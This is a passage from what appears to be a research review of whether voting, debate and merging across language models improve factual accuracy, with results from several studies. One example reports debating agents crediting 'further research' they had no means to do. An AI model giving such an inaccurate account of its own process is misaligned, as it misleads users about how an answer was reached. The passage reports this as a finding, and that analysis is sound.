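The type of task probably matters too. Models can solve an equation in different ways, but they will all get the same number if they make no mistakes. A mistake can happen at any step and lead to many different wrong numbers, so wrong answers are less likely to match.

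Recalling which article of a Colombian statute applies involves no such steps. A model that hasn't learned the article can only produce a plausible one, and other models may produce the same one. The legal questions mostly tested recall, and the two models designed for reasoning averaged 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the other 13.

None of these studies separates the effect of recall from that of question format. The mathematics problems had open answers, while the recall tests offered two to ten options, and wrong answers coincide more often when there are few to choose from. Open questions about obscure facts might produce a different pattern. When models guess different dates for someone's birthday, voting can't identify the right one, but the disagreement shows that the system should abstain.

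### Learning which answers to trust

A simple vote gives every model the same weight, which is a disadvantage when some are better than others. Weighting each vote by the model's overall accuracy didn't help in Liu's study, where the results stayed within about one point of the simple vote. A system could instead learn from examples when to choose the minority answer.

In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a small neural network to do this with answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The network's inputs for each answer included the answer's similarity to the others, the model's stated confidence, the model's accuracy on similar questions and a score for the quality of the reasoning. The average score across four tests was 52.2% for a majority vote, 55.6% for the best single model and 60.3% for the trained network.

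On a group of TruthfulQA questions that had both a plausible falsehood and an option such as "I don't know", the majority vote chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time, the best single model 33.7% and the network 26.1%. The network seems to have learned that the most popular answer is sometimes wrong.

These results warrant caution because Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. The method also needs about 3,200 questions with known answers for training, and it would need retraining whenever a model changed. Kallem warns that the network may do worse on new kinds of question, where agreement may follow different patterns.

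*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* adapts the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the judgements of human annotators whose reliability is unknown, to answers from language models. The method estimates the true answers and each annotator's reliability together. An annotator who often matches the probable answers gets more weight, and the new weights change which answers seem probable. On three sets of open questions, the adapted method was better than earlier ones at finding true answers and at abstaining from false ones. However, the basic Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators err independently, so several models that made the same error could raise one another's estimated reliability.

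### How often a consistent answer is wrong

A system that uses agreement as a warning signal must abstain when agreement is low and answer when it is high. Ding examined how well this works for one model at a time. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per GPQA or AIME question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000.

Across models, prompts and tests, the correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right was always positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on GPQA, where at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but no less accurate.

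Ding found something similar in a smaller check of Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached the same level of agreement. No single agreement threshold is therefore safe for every model, and agreement is not necessarily most reliable in the most capable model of a family.

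Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. A model can look certain just because it tends to pick a particular position in the list.

Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to take. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. But sending low-agreement questions to a larger model was less accurate than using GPT-4.1-mini on every question (30% to 36%, compared with 40%), because the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate.

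### What a second model adds to the warning

A second model is most likely to help with errors that the first makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Ding found a much higher overlap of 50% to 71% between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Counting all of the first model's consistent errors is more relevant for a warning system, because the models also disagree when the second one is right.

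In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much one model's sampled answers vary, then added a measure of how much they differ from other models' answers. They calculated the second measure by taking the similarity of the model's answers to each other and subtracting their similarity to other models' answers. For example, if the average similarities were 0.95 and 0.60, the difference would be 0.35.

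Disagreement between models can flag answers that one model repeats consistently but other models don't support. Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, when one model's own samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. A score that combined both measures was better for deciding when to abstain than a score based on one model's samples alone.

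In Liu's test, four models from different companies each answered every question once, and the system gave an answer only if all four agreed. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage (the share of questions answered).

| Test | Answering every question: right / wrong | Answering only if unanimous: right / wrong / withheld |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96 / 4 | 85 / 0.4 / 15 |
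| OlympiadBench | 73 / 27 | 49 / 4 / 47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46 / 54 | 34 / 14 / 52 |
| GPQA | 37 / 63 | 10 / 3 / 87 |

Answering only when all the models agreed removed most of the wrong answers on every test, but it also withheld many right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On MMLU-Pro, the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from −8 to 19. On MATH-500 it fell from 91 to 84, because the rule withheld 11 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, the rule would raise the MATH-500 score from 56 to 81.

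Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure is probably too low, because Liu found that two of the six unanimous errors were right answers that the grader had rejected for their format.

Agreement between different models isn't always a better sign that an answer is correct than agreement between repeated samples from one model. Liu found that on AIME 2024, agreement between different models had an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than agreement between the same number of samples from one model, even though the mixed group's answers were more accurate. Till and colleagues found a small advantage for mixed teams, but it was reliable only when the members were strong and well matched. They took several samples from each model, whereas Liu took one from each model in the mixed group.

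Checking for disagreement can also save computation. Liu asked two models first and added two more only when the first pair disagreed. This was as accurate as always asking four models in all five tests. It needed an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA, where the first pair disagreed on 70% of questions.

### Models that probe one another

Besides comparing finished answers, models can test whether an answer withstands criticism. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on using several models in this way, proposed two methods for deciding when to abstain.

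In the cooperative method, other models review a proposed answer, and a judge model reads the reviews and decides whether to accept the answer or abstain. In the competitive method, other models write alternative answers, each with a passage of supporting information. The original model answers the question again after reading each passage. If it changes its answer in most of these trials, the system abstains.

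For example, if one model answers that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, another might write a convincing paragraph that says it opened in 1889. If the first model switches to 1889, the system treats the switch as a sign that the model was uncertain.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four tasks. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, one of the new methods beat all 11 existing ones, by up to 19.3%.

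The benefit depended on which model was being reviewed and whether it reviewed itself. On MMLU, Mistral-7B made the right decision 71% of the time when other models reviewed its answers and 56% when it reviewed them itself in several expert roles. ChatGPT, the strongest of the three models, did better with its own reviews (73%) than with those of other models (66%).

A method can also get a high share of its answers right while leaving many questions unanswered. With the competitive method, 95% of ChatGPT's answers on MMLU were right, but the published scores imply that it answered only about 34 of every 100 questions, 32 correctly and 2 wrongly. A simpler method, which abstained when ChatGPT's own samples disagreed too much, gave about 61 right answers and 19 wrong ones. The competitive method is better if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but the simpler one has the higher net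 score, 42 compared with 31.

### Which use has stronger support

The evidence for using disagreement between models as a warning is stronger than the evidence for using a vote to choose the answer. When a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so disagreement always means that at least one model is wrong. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, and a vote can then choose it. A warning is less demanding because it only has to flag that an answer is doubtful.

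The results broadly fit this reasoning. Carefully chosen teams beat their best member by about 1%, and voting produced larger gains mainly in mathematics or in comparisons with weaker models. Withholding disputed answers removed most of the errors on all four tests in the table above, including the two where voting barely helped.

There is a stronger case for having a warning that an answer may be wrong than for using different models to produce it. Sampling a single model repeatedly also reveals many doubtful answers, and sometimes ranks them better than comparing models does. A second model helps most clearly by exposing errors that the first repeats every time. To show that this justifies using a second model, researchers need to compare the two systems when they answer the same share of questions, since either can avoid errors by answering less often.

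## Does debate between models make their answers more factual?

In a debate, a minority of models with good reasons can persuade the others, which a vote doesn't allow. But a model with the right answer can also drop it because the others disagree. Debate makes answers more factual only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and the extra computation is worthwhile only when the result is better than taking the most common of the debaters' first answers.

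### The original experiment

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, describe the best-known form of debate, which they first released in 2023. It uses copies of one model, in most of their tests three copies of GPT-3.5:

1. Each copy answers the question alone.
2. A program pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, and asks it to treat them as advice and give an updated answer.
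3. The program repeats this with the new answers for a set number of rounds, usually two.
4. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

For example, when asked where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born, one copy answered Spain and another answered Cuba. After reading each other's answers, both gave Cuba, which was right. Both credited "further research", although the procedure gave them no way to look anything up.

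Du and colleagues used three tests of factuality. In the main test, the copies wrote short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, and a judge model compared each biography with a list of true statements about the person. The other two were exam questions from MMLU and a test of whether the model could name a legal move in a chess game.

| Method | Biographies | MMLU | Legal chess moves |
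|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 66.0% | 63.9% | 29.3% |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 68.3% | 57.7% | 38.8% |
| Vote | – | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Debate | 73.8% | 71.1% | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on all three tests. But on MMLU it beat voting by only 4 points, and each score had a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Each debater also wrote at least two answers, compared with one for each voter. The biography test has no voting result because voting doesn't work for long answers.

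The biography score also rewards leaving things out. The judge decided whether the biography agreed with each true statement on a list, contradicted it or left it uncertain, and the score ignored the uncertain cases. Suppose a biography agrees with five of ten statements, contradicts three and doesn't mention two. It scores 5/8, or 63%. If the debaters then delete two of the false claims, the score rises to 5/6, or 83%, although the biography contains no new true facts. Du and colleagues observed that debaters tended to drop facts they disagreed on. Readers are better off without a false date, but the score can't show how much of the 8-point gain came from corrections and how much from shorter or vaguer biographies.

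Another researcher later repeated the biography test with newer OpenAI models and found that the two debaters mostly copied each other's text instead of examining it. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient judge until the researcher added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to answer "uncertain" if the biography neither supported nor refuted a statement. After that, it answered "uncertain" more often than any other judge. Uncertain cases are left out of the score, so a new judge or prompt could change the result even if the biographies stayed the same.

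### Does debate add anything to a vote?

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several debate systems with simpler methods and found that debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency (a vote among samples from one model). Debate was also more sensitive to its settings. After tuning, particularly of how readily the agents agreed with each other, some debate systems did better than every simpler method in the comparison. Debate therefore shows some promise, but users can't count on that result with default settings.

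In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a small model and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with votes taken after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests for the version in which every copy reads every other copy's answer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
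|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Llama's score rose by about 10 points with a vote and no discussion, then fell by 3 over two rounds of debate, so the vote accounts for more than the whole gain. Most of Qwen's loss from debate was in arithmetic, where it scored 99% with the vote alone and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without the arithmetic test, Qwen's averages for the vote and the debate are almost equal, at about 73%.

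The test closest to factual recall was a set of MMLU questions on professional medicine. Qwen scored 79.4% with a vote and 80.5% after debate, a difference of three questions out of 272. Llama scored 82.0% with a vote and 78.7% after two rounds of debate.

Results for other small models are mixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, ran four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six of the same tests. On average, standard debate scored 3 points higher than a vote for the smallest model, 7 points lower for the next smallest, and within about a point of it for the other two.

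Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent raises each answer's weight by the number of agents that gave it.

Suppose an agent answering the Forth Bridge question starts with a weight of 6 for 1890, the right year, and 4 for 1889, so its belief in 1890 is 60%. That belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five agents answer 1890, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if all five answer 1889. But if all the agents started with the same weights, three of the five will answer 1890 on average, which keeps the expected belief at 9/15, or 60%. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but the expected belief stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

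The theorem leaves out the arguments that should make debate work, because the agents in its model only count answers. If good arguments changed language models' answers more often than bad ones did, the models' average accuracy would rise with each round. In the experiments it stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the models gained little from one another's arguments.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because it makes their answers more alike. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

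### Right answers lost and wrong answers fixed

Debate puts more correct answers at risk in an accurate group of models than in a weak one. Suppose a group answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If debate turns 5% of the right answers wrong, the group loses four correct answers, so debate must fix more than 20% of the 20 wrong answers to improve accuracy.

The literature review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a workshop study that found more right answers turning wrong than wrong answers turning right. It also reports that a single model checking its own work without outside feedback changes right answers to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. This fits the drop in accuracy from 63.9% to 57.7% that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU when GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers.

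Choi and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer. They used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.0% in medicine and from 50.0% to 68.3% in formal logic. These figures overstate what any real system could do, because an agent that guesses the right option also keeps it.

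Under a more realistic rule, each agent kept its answer if that answer matched the majority in the previous round. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the vote without debate. The rule helped mainly by making the debate more like a vote.

### Why debaters give way

Researchers call the habit of adopting other agents' answers "conformity." One likely cause is the training on instructions and human preferences that turns a model into a helpful assistant. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable" and suspected this cause, and the researcher who repeated their biography test suggested it too.

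The debate format makes this worse. Each agent reads the other answers in its prompt, so an answer that three agents gave appears three times, often with similar reasoning. The repetition looks like support even when the agents have made the same mistake. The agents also don't look anything up, so a disputed date stays as uncertain as before.

Even so, Du and colleagues found that the agents became more confident, with the model giving higher probabilities to its own words in each successive round. Users therefore can't tell from a confident, unanimous final answer whether the agents found a good argument or just converged without one.

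Models change their answers more readily on some questions than on others. When all the copies of a model gave the same answer at the start, Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade one of them to change it. They suggest that how easily a model is persuaded could be a measure of its confidence. This resistance helps models keep well-known facts, but it also makes firmly held misconceptions hard to correct. Larger models also seem to conform less to the answers they see, and small models seem to be the most easily swayed, according to the review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*.

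Prompting agents to be slower to agree can help. When Du and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems, it led to more correct final answers. Telling agents to take opposing sides is less promising. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents that compete produce misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus filter out informative disagreements. *M3MAD-Bench*, a 2026 comparison of debate methods, found that collaborative debate did better than adversarial debate.

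In Nguyen and colleagues' debate system, another copy of the model picks out the answers that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and the agents read only those in the next round. If two agents answer 1889 and one answers 1890, the two in the majority read only the case for 1890. This method scored higher on average than both a vote and ordinary debate for all four models, but in professional medicine it beat the vote by no more than 1.5 points.

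### Debate with an equal budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each system the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the whole budget. In the debate, two agents shared it while they answered and then criticised each other, and another agent wrote the final answer.

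The questions came from two tests, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each question required several facts, such as who designed a particular bridge and where that engineer was born. The table shows accuracy averaged over both tests and four models.

| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
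| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was the most consistent of the five multi-agent designs in the study, but the single agent scored higher at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left no system enough room for useful reasoning. At the two largest budgets the difference was under one point, so the results show that debate had no advantage but are much weaker evidence that it did harm.

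Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone. But Gemini models tended to stop thinking long before they reached the limit. Prompting the model to consider several interpretations of the question before answering raised its solo score to 45.5%. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from getting the model to think for longer.

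Tran and Kiela back up their results with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent can see, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages made from C can't contain more information about the answer than C does, so a perfect reader of C would never do worse than a perfect reader of M.

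Real models don't use all the information in their input perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input words with random ones, a chain of agents working step by step beat the single agent. The theorem also has little bearing on debates between different models, because one model may have learned a fact that another didn't, and a message containing that fact can help the other model.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a workshop study that matched budgets by running time instead. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, a difference within the study's margin of error. In the same study, no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single ordinary answer from the 70-billion-parameter version. Where a better model is available, switching to it may improve factual accuracy more than any debate would.

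### Where debate does better

Several studies do favour debate, and many of them differ from the negative ones by using different models or by comparing the debate with a single answer instead of a vote.

ReConcile, a 2024 system by Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, holds a round-table discussion among models from different families. According to the review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using different models contributed more than any other part of the design, and debate among copies of one model wasn't effective. Du and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a test with only 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Google's Bard 11, but together they solved 17. In one case both started with wrong answers, and ChatGPT found the right one after reading Bard's solution. Chen and colleagues also paired different models to test a debate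 format that asks agents to be informative instead of persuasive, and it detected errors better than earlier formats.

In the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) argues that most debate research has failed because it uses similar agents and encourages them to cooperate. The thesis draws on a theory that people evolved to reason in arguments with others, where they put little effort into their own case but judge other people's strictly. Pecher reports that debate among a suitably diverse set of models improved their answers to questionnaires, even when some of the models did poorly alone.

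The human evidence in the thesis also suggests that debate helps less when the right answer can't be proved in discussion. About 90% of people fail the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, when working alone, but 70% to 80% of small groups succeed if at least one member sees the solution. That member can prove the solution to the others, whereas a debater who remembers that a bridge opened in 1890 can only assert the year, perhaps with some plausible detail, and a debater who believes it was 1889 can do the same. This may be why the mathematics examples look so much better than the factual ones, although Choi and colleagues also found that debate did the most harm in arithmetic.

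*M3MAD-Bench* found that standard debate beat a single agent for most of its models and tests, while some other debate designs did worse than a single agent. Because the single agent answered only once, these results can't separate the effect of discussion from that of extra attempts. Research on groups of different models has a similar gap. These groups may do well because their members know different things, in which case a vote among the members could do equally well. To tell whether discussion helps, researchers need to compare debating and voting by the same group.

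Few possible debate designs have been tested fairly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use a similar setup, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote settles the result. The field adopted this setup by convention, not because systematic comparisons had favoured it.

### A clinical test that scored the reasoning

Most of these studies count correct final answers. A doctor who uses a model also reads its reasoning, and a correct diagnosis can come with false claims about the patient or the drug. Jang and colleagues therefore scored each response separately for its task result and for hallucinations in its written reasoning.

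They compared a single agent with a panel, a debate and a hierarchy, each made up of copies of one model. The panel had a diagnostician, a pharmacist, a fact-checker and the moderator that keeps only conclusions with at least two supporters. The debate had three agents, two rounds of revision and a final agent that combined the answers. The hierarchy was the layered system of seven calls, in which the last agent writes the final version.

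The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, all with their extended reasoning modes switched off. Each combination of model and system handled 200 items from each of three tasks:

- MedExpQA consists of medical exam questions. The judge model checked the reasoning for factuality, against an expert's explanation and medical reference texts.
- EHRNoteQA asks about a patient's hospital discharge notes. The judge checked faithfulness to the notes.
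- MIMIC-DI asks the system to find unsupported statements in a discharge summary and explain what is wrong with each. The judge checked whether the explanations were faithful to the hospital record.

In this study, the hallucination rate is the share of claims in the reasoning that the judge marked as hallucinated, averaged over the responses.

Multi-agent systems did somewhat better than single agents. Across four models, three multi-agent systems and three tasks, the multi-agent system scored higher in 23 of 36 comparisons. Some of those differences are too small to be reliable, and 36 coin tosses would produce at least 23 heads about 7% of the time. The best result on every task came from a multi-agent system, but the gains on the two question-answering tasks were small. On MedExpQA, DeepSeek scored 87.5% alone and 89.5% with its best multi-agent system, a difference of four questions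 out of 200. GPT-5.4-mini improved more at finding unsupported statements. Its score on that task, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.415 to 0.497.

Hallucination didn't follow the same pattern. In 12 of the 36 comparisons, the change was large enough to rule out zero with 95% confidence, far more than the two or so that chance would produce. Four of the 12 were decreases, all for GPT-5.4-mini. The other eight were increases, spread over the remaining three models. These are the rates for the models at the two extremes:

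| Model and task | Alone | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, MedExpQA | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedExpQA | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, EHRNoteQA | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, EHRNoteQA | 14.2% | 13.9% | 15.2% | 14.6% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of system. Llama did worst in the debate on both tasks, which fits the finding that small models conform most. But no system was reliably better than another across all the models. Adding agents didn't help either. When Jang and colleagues expanded each system from three agents to seven, only one of 12 comparisons showed a clear change.

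Models with higher task scores hallucinated less, so it's reasonable to treat a high score as a good sign when comparing models. Across the four ways of using a single model, however, the correlation between task score and hallucination was strongly negative in some cases and strongly positive in others. Each correlation rests on only four points, so the individual values mean little. Still, a hospital that moves from one agent to a panel and sees accuracy rise can't assume that the reasoning has become more reliable.

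### Fewer contradictions, more claims that nobody can check

On MedExpQA, Jang and colleagues counted contradictions, which a reader could look up and disprove, separately from fabrications, which no reference can confirm or disprove. DeepSeek's panel reduced contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% of the claims in its reasoning but increased fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%, so counting only contradictions would have shown an improvement.

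GPT-5.4-mini was the only model that improved on both measures. It produced the fewest contradictions with the hierarchy and the fewest fabrications with the panel. With Qwen and Llama, every multi-agent system produced more contradictions and more fabrications than the single agent.

Some of these "fabrications" are probably true, because the label depends on what the references cover. In a pilot, Jang and colleagues took 336 claims that the expert explanations had not settled. The passages supplied with the test settled 42% of them, while a search of the team's own, larger collection settled 68%. The fabrication rate is therefore an upper limit. The labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 64% of a sample of MedExpQA claims. The comparison between systems is more dependable than the rates themselves, because every system was scored with the same judge and references,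 but a change of a point or less deserves little weight.

### Which model has the last word

Jang and colleagues then replaced only the final agent in the hierarchy. With Llama in every position, 14.8% of the claims on MedExpQA were contradictions. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from the same Llama drafts, the rate fell to 4.4%, and fabrications fell from 17.7% to 10.6%.

The apparent gain from mixing models disappears in comparison with GPT-5.4-mini alone, which had rates of 4.2% and 11.0%. Adding six calls to Llama gave no measurable improvement over a single call to the better model.

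The reverse arrangement also worked. When Llama wrote the final answer from drafts by GPT-5.4-mini, the contradiction rate was 3.1%, close to the 3.4% for a hierarchy made up only of GPT-5.4-mini. The rate was high only when the drafts and the final agent were both weak.

Combining two strong models brought no extra benefit. When DeepSeek wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, the rate was 3.6%, no lower than when GPT-5.4-mini worked with copies of itself. It should have been lower if the two models had corrected each other's mistakes.

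### What happens when a model sees its errors

In every multi-agent system in the study, a model reads existing answers and writes a better one. Jang and colleagues suspected that the benefit of collaboration depends on how well a model does this. To test this, they took the single-agent responses that contained hallucinations, gave each model a list of its own hallucinated claims, and asked it to answer again. For each contradicted claim on MedExpQA, the list included the passage that refuted it.

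| Model | Change in contradictions | Change in fabrications | Average change from collaboration, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10% (not significant) | +8% (not significant) | +1.7 points |

The four models ranked in the same order for how well they used corrections and how well they did in collaboration. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so this match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Llama also introduced contradictions as it rewrote, and on EHRNoteQA the number of contradictory pairs of claims rose from 17 to 25.

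In the correction test, DeepSeek removed nearly a third of its contradictions when given a list of them, but on average collaboration didn't reduce its hallucinations. Being able to use a correction is therefore not enough. The errors in the test had already been found by a judge with access to reference texts, whereas agents in a debate have to find them unaided, and another agent's objection may itself be wrong.

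The study's main limit is that nearly all its systems used copies of one model. Different models worked together only when Jang and colleagues replaced the final agent, and even then they never debated as equals. None of the systems could search for information, and each combination ran only once. The results are strong evidence against assuming that a same-model panel or debate will reduce hallucination, but they don't show how a debate among different, similarly strong models would compare with a vote among them.

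## Does merging several models' answers produce a more factual one?

A model that merges several drafts of a long answer could produce a more factual answer than any of the drafts if it combined the true details from each draft and left out the false ones. But it can also drop true details, keep false ones or add new mistakes.

### From LLM-Blender to councils

LLM-Blender, which Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin published in 2023, was an early system for merging several models' answers. One model compares the candidate answers in pairs and ranks them, and another fuses the highest-ranked ones into a new answer. The ranking is meant to keep poor answers out of the merged answer.

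Mixture-of-Agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues released in 2024, merges answers repeatedly, in layers. Several models answer the question, each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes a new one, and a final model merges the last layer's answers. The hierarchy in Jang and colleagues' clinical study has the same structure.

The evidence for these early systems came largely from preference tests. In AlpacaEval, a main test for Mixture-of-Agents, a judge model compares two answers to the same request and picks one. It doesn't check each claim against a source, and it may pick an answer for being clearer or more complete. This favors answers that draw on several drafts, even if they contain just as many false claims.

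Wenzhe Li and colleagues then tested whether the gains came from using different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, samples the best single model several times and merges its answers. It often did better than merging answers from different models, because adding weaker models hurt the quality of the drafts more than the extra diversity helped. A fair test of a multi-model merger therefore has to compare it with both a single answer from its best model and several merged answers from that model.

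The name "council" became popular after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program called LLM Council in 2025. Its models answer separately and rank one another's anonymised answers, and a "chairman" model writes the final answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, and Microsoft have since added councils to their products.

### A claim that only one model makes

Suppose three models each write a short history of the Forth Bridge, and all three name the engineers and give 1890 as the opening year. Only model A adds that the Prince of Wales drove in the last rivet, which is true. Only model C mentions a riveter who whistled hymns, which no record supports. A merging model that can't look anything up finds each of these two claims in only one draft. Keeping only what at least two drafts share would remove both the true claim and the unsupported one, while keeping everything would leave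 both in.

This problem doesn't arise in quite the same way when models vote on short answers, because answers of 1889 and 1890 conflict. Someone writing a history may know the prince was there and leave him out in favor of other details. A missing second mention is therefore much weaker evidence against a claim than a conflicting answer would be.

Suppose the three drafts share 20 claims, 19 of which are true. Another 20 claims each appear in only one draft, and 12 of those are true.

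| Merging rule | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only shared claims | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Also keep half of the single-draft claims, at random | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| Keep everything | 31 | 9 | 78% |

These rules only trade precision for detail; they don't recognise which claims are true. A merging model that could identify the true claims among those found in only one draft would end up with 31 true claims and one false one. To do that, it would have to use its own knowledge or any reasons and sources in the drafts.

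### Fewer unsupported claims in the spring tests

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested merging recent models' answers in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. The paper changed so much between its spring and September versions that the two sets of results have to be considered separately.

The April version tested a system called Council Mode, in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered separately and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro wrote the final answer. None of the models could search the web in the two main tests. The first used 1,200 prompts from HaluEval, a benchmark released in 2023. GPT-5.4 also acted as judge, splitting each answer into claims and marking those that the reference information didn't support. Half of the prompts asked for summaries, so the result combines faithfulness with factuality. The second test was TruthfulQA, a set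 of questions about popular misconceptions.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | Council Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, HaluEval prompts | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | 74.8% | 82.6% |
| Informative answers, TruthfulQA | 88.2% | 91.3% |

These are large improvements. The council also gave more informative answers on TruthfulQA, so it didn't become more truthful there by evading questions. The HaluEval figure is harder to interpret, because the share of unsupported claims doesn't measure how much information the answers contained.

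GPT-5.4 was both a council member and the judge, which could have biased the results. To check this, two people labelled 200 of the answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge was about as accurate on GPT-5.4's answers as on those of other models. Wu and colleagues published the totals and the code but not the individual answers, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

The council also used more computation. It cost about 4.2 times as much as a single model, and Seed 2.0 Pro ran at its maximum reasoning setting with twice the output limit of the three experts.

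Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the variety of models. On their own set of questions from professional fields such as law and medicine, the council scored 91.7% for quality. The score was still 89.5% when the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini did the merging, but only 83.1% when three copies of GPT-5.4 replaced the three different experts. This comparison favours the mixed council because GPT-5.4 wasn't its strongest member on either HaluEval or TruthfulQA. Self-MoA's approach would have used three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 instead.

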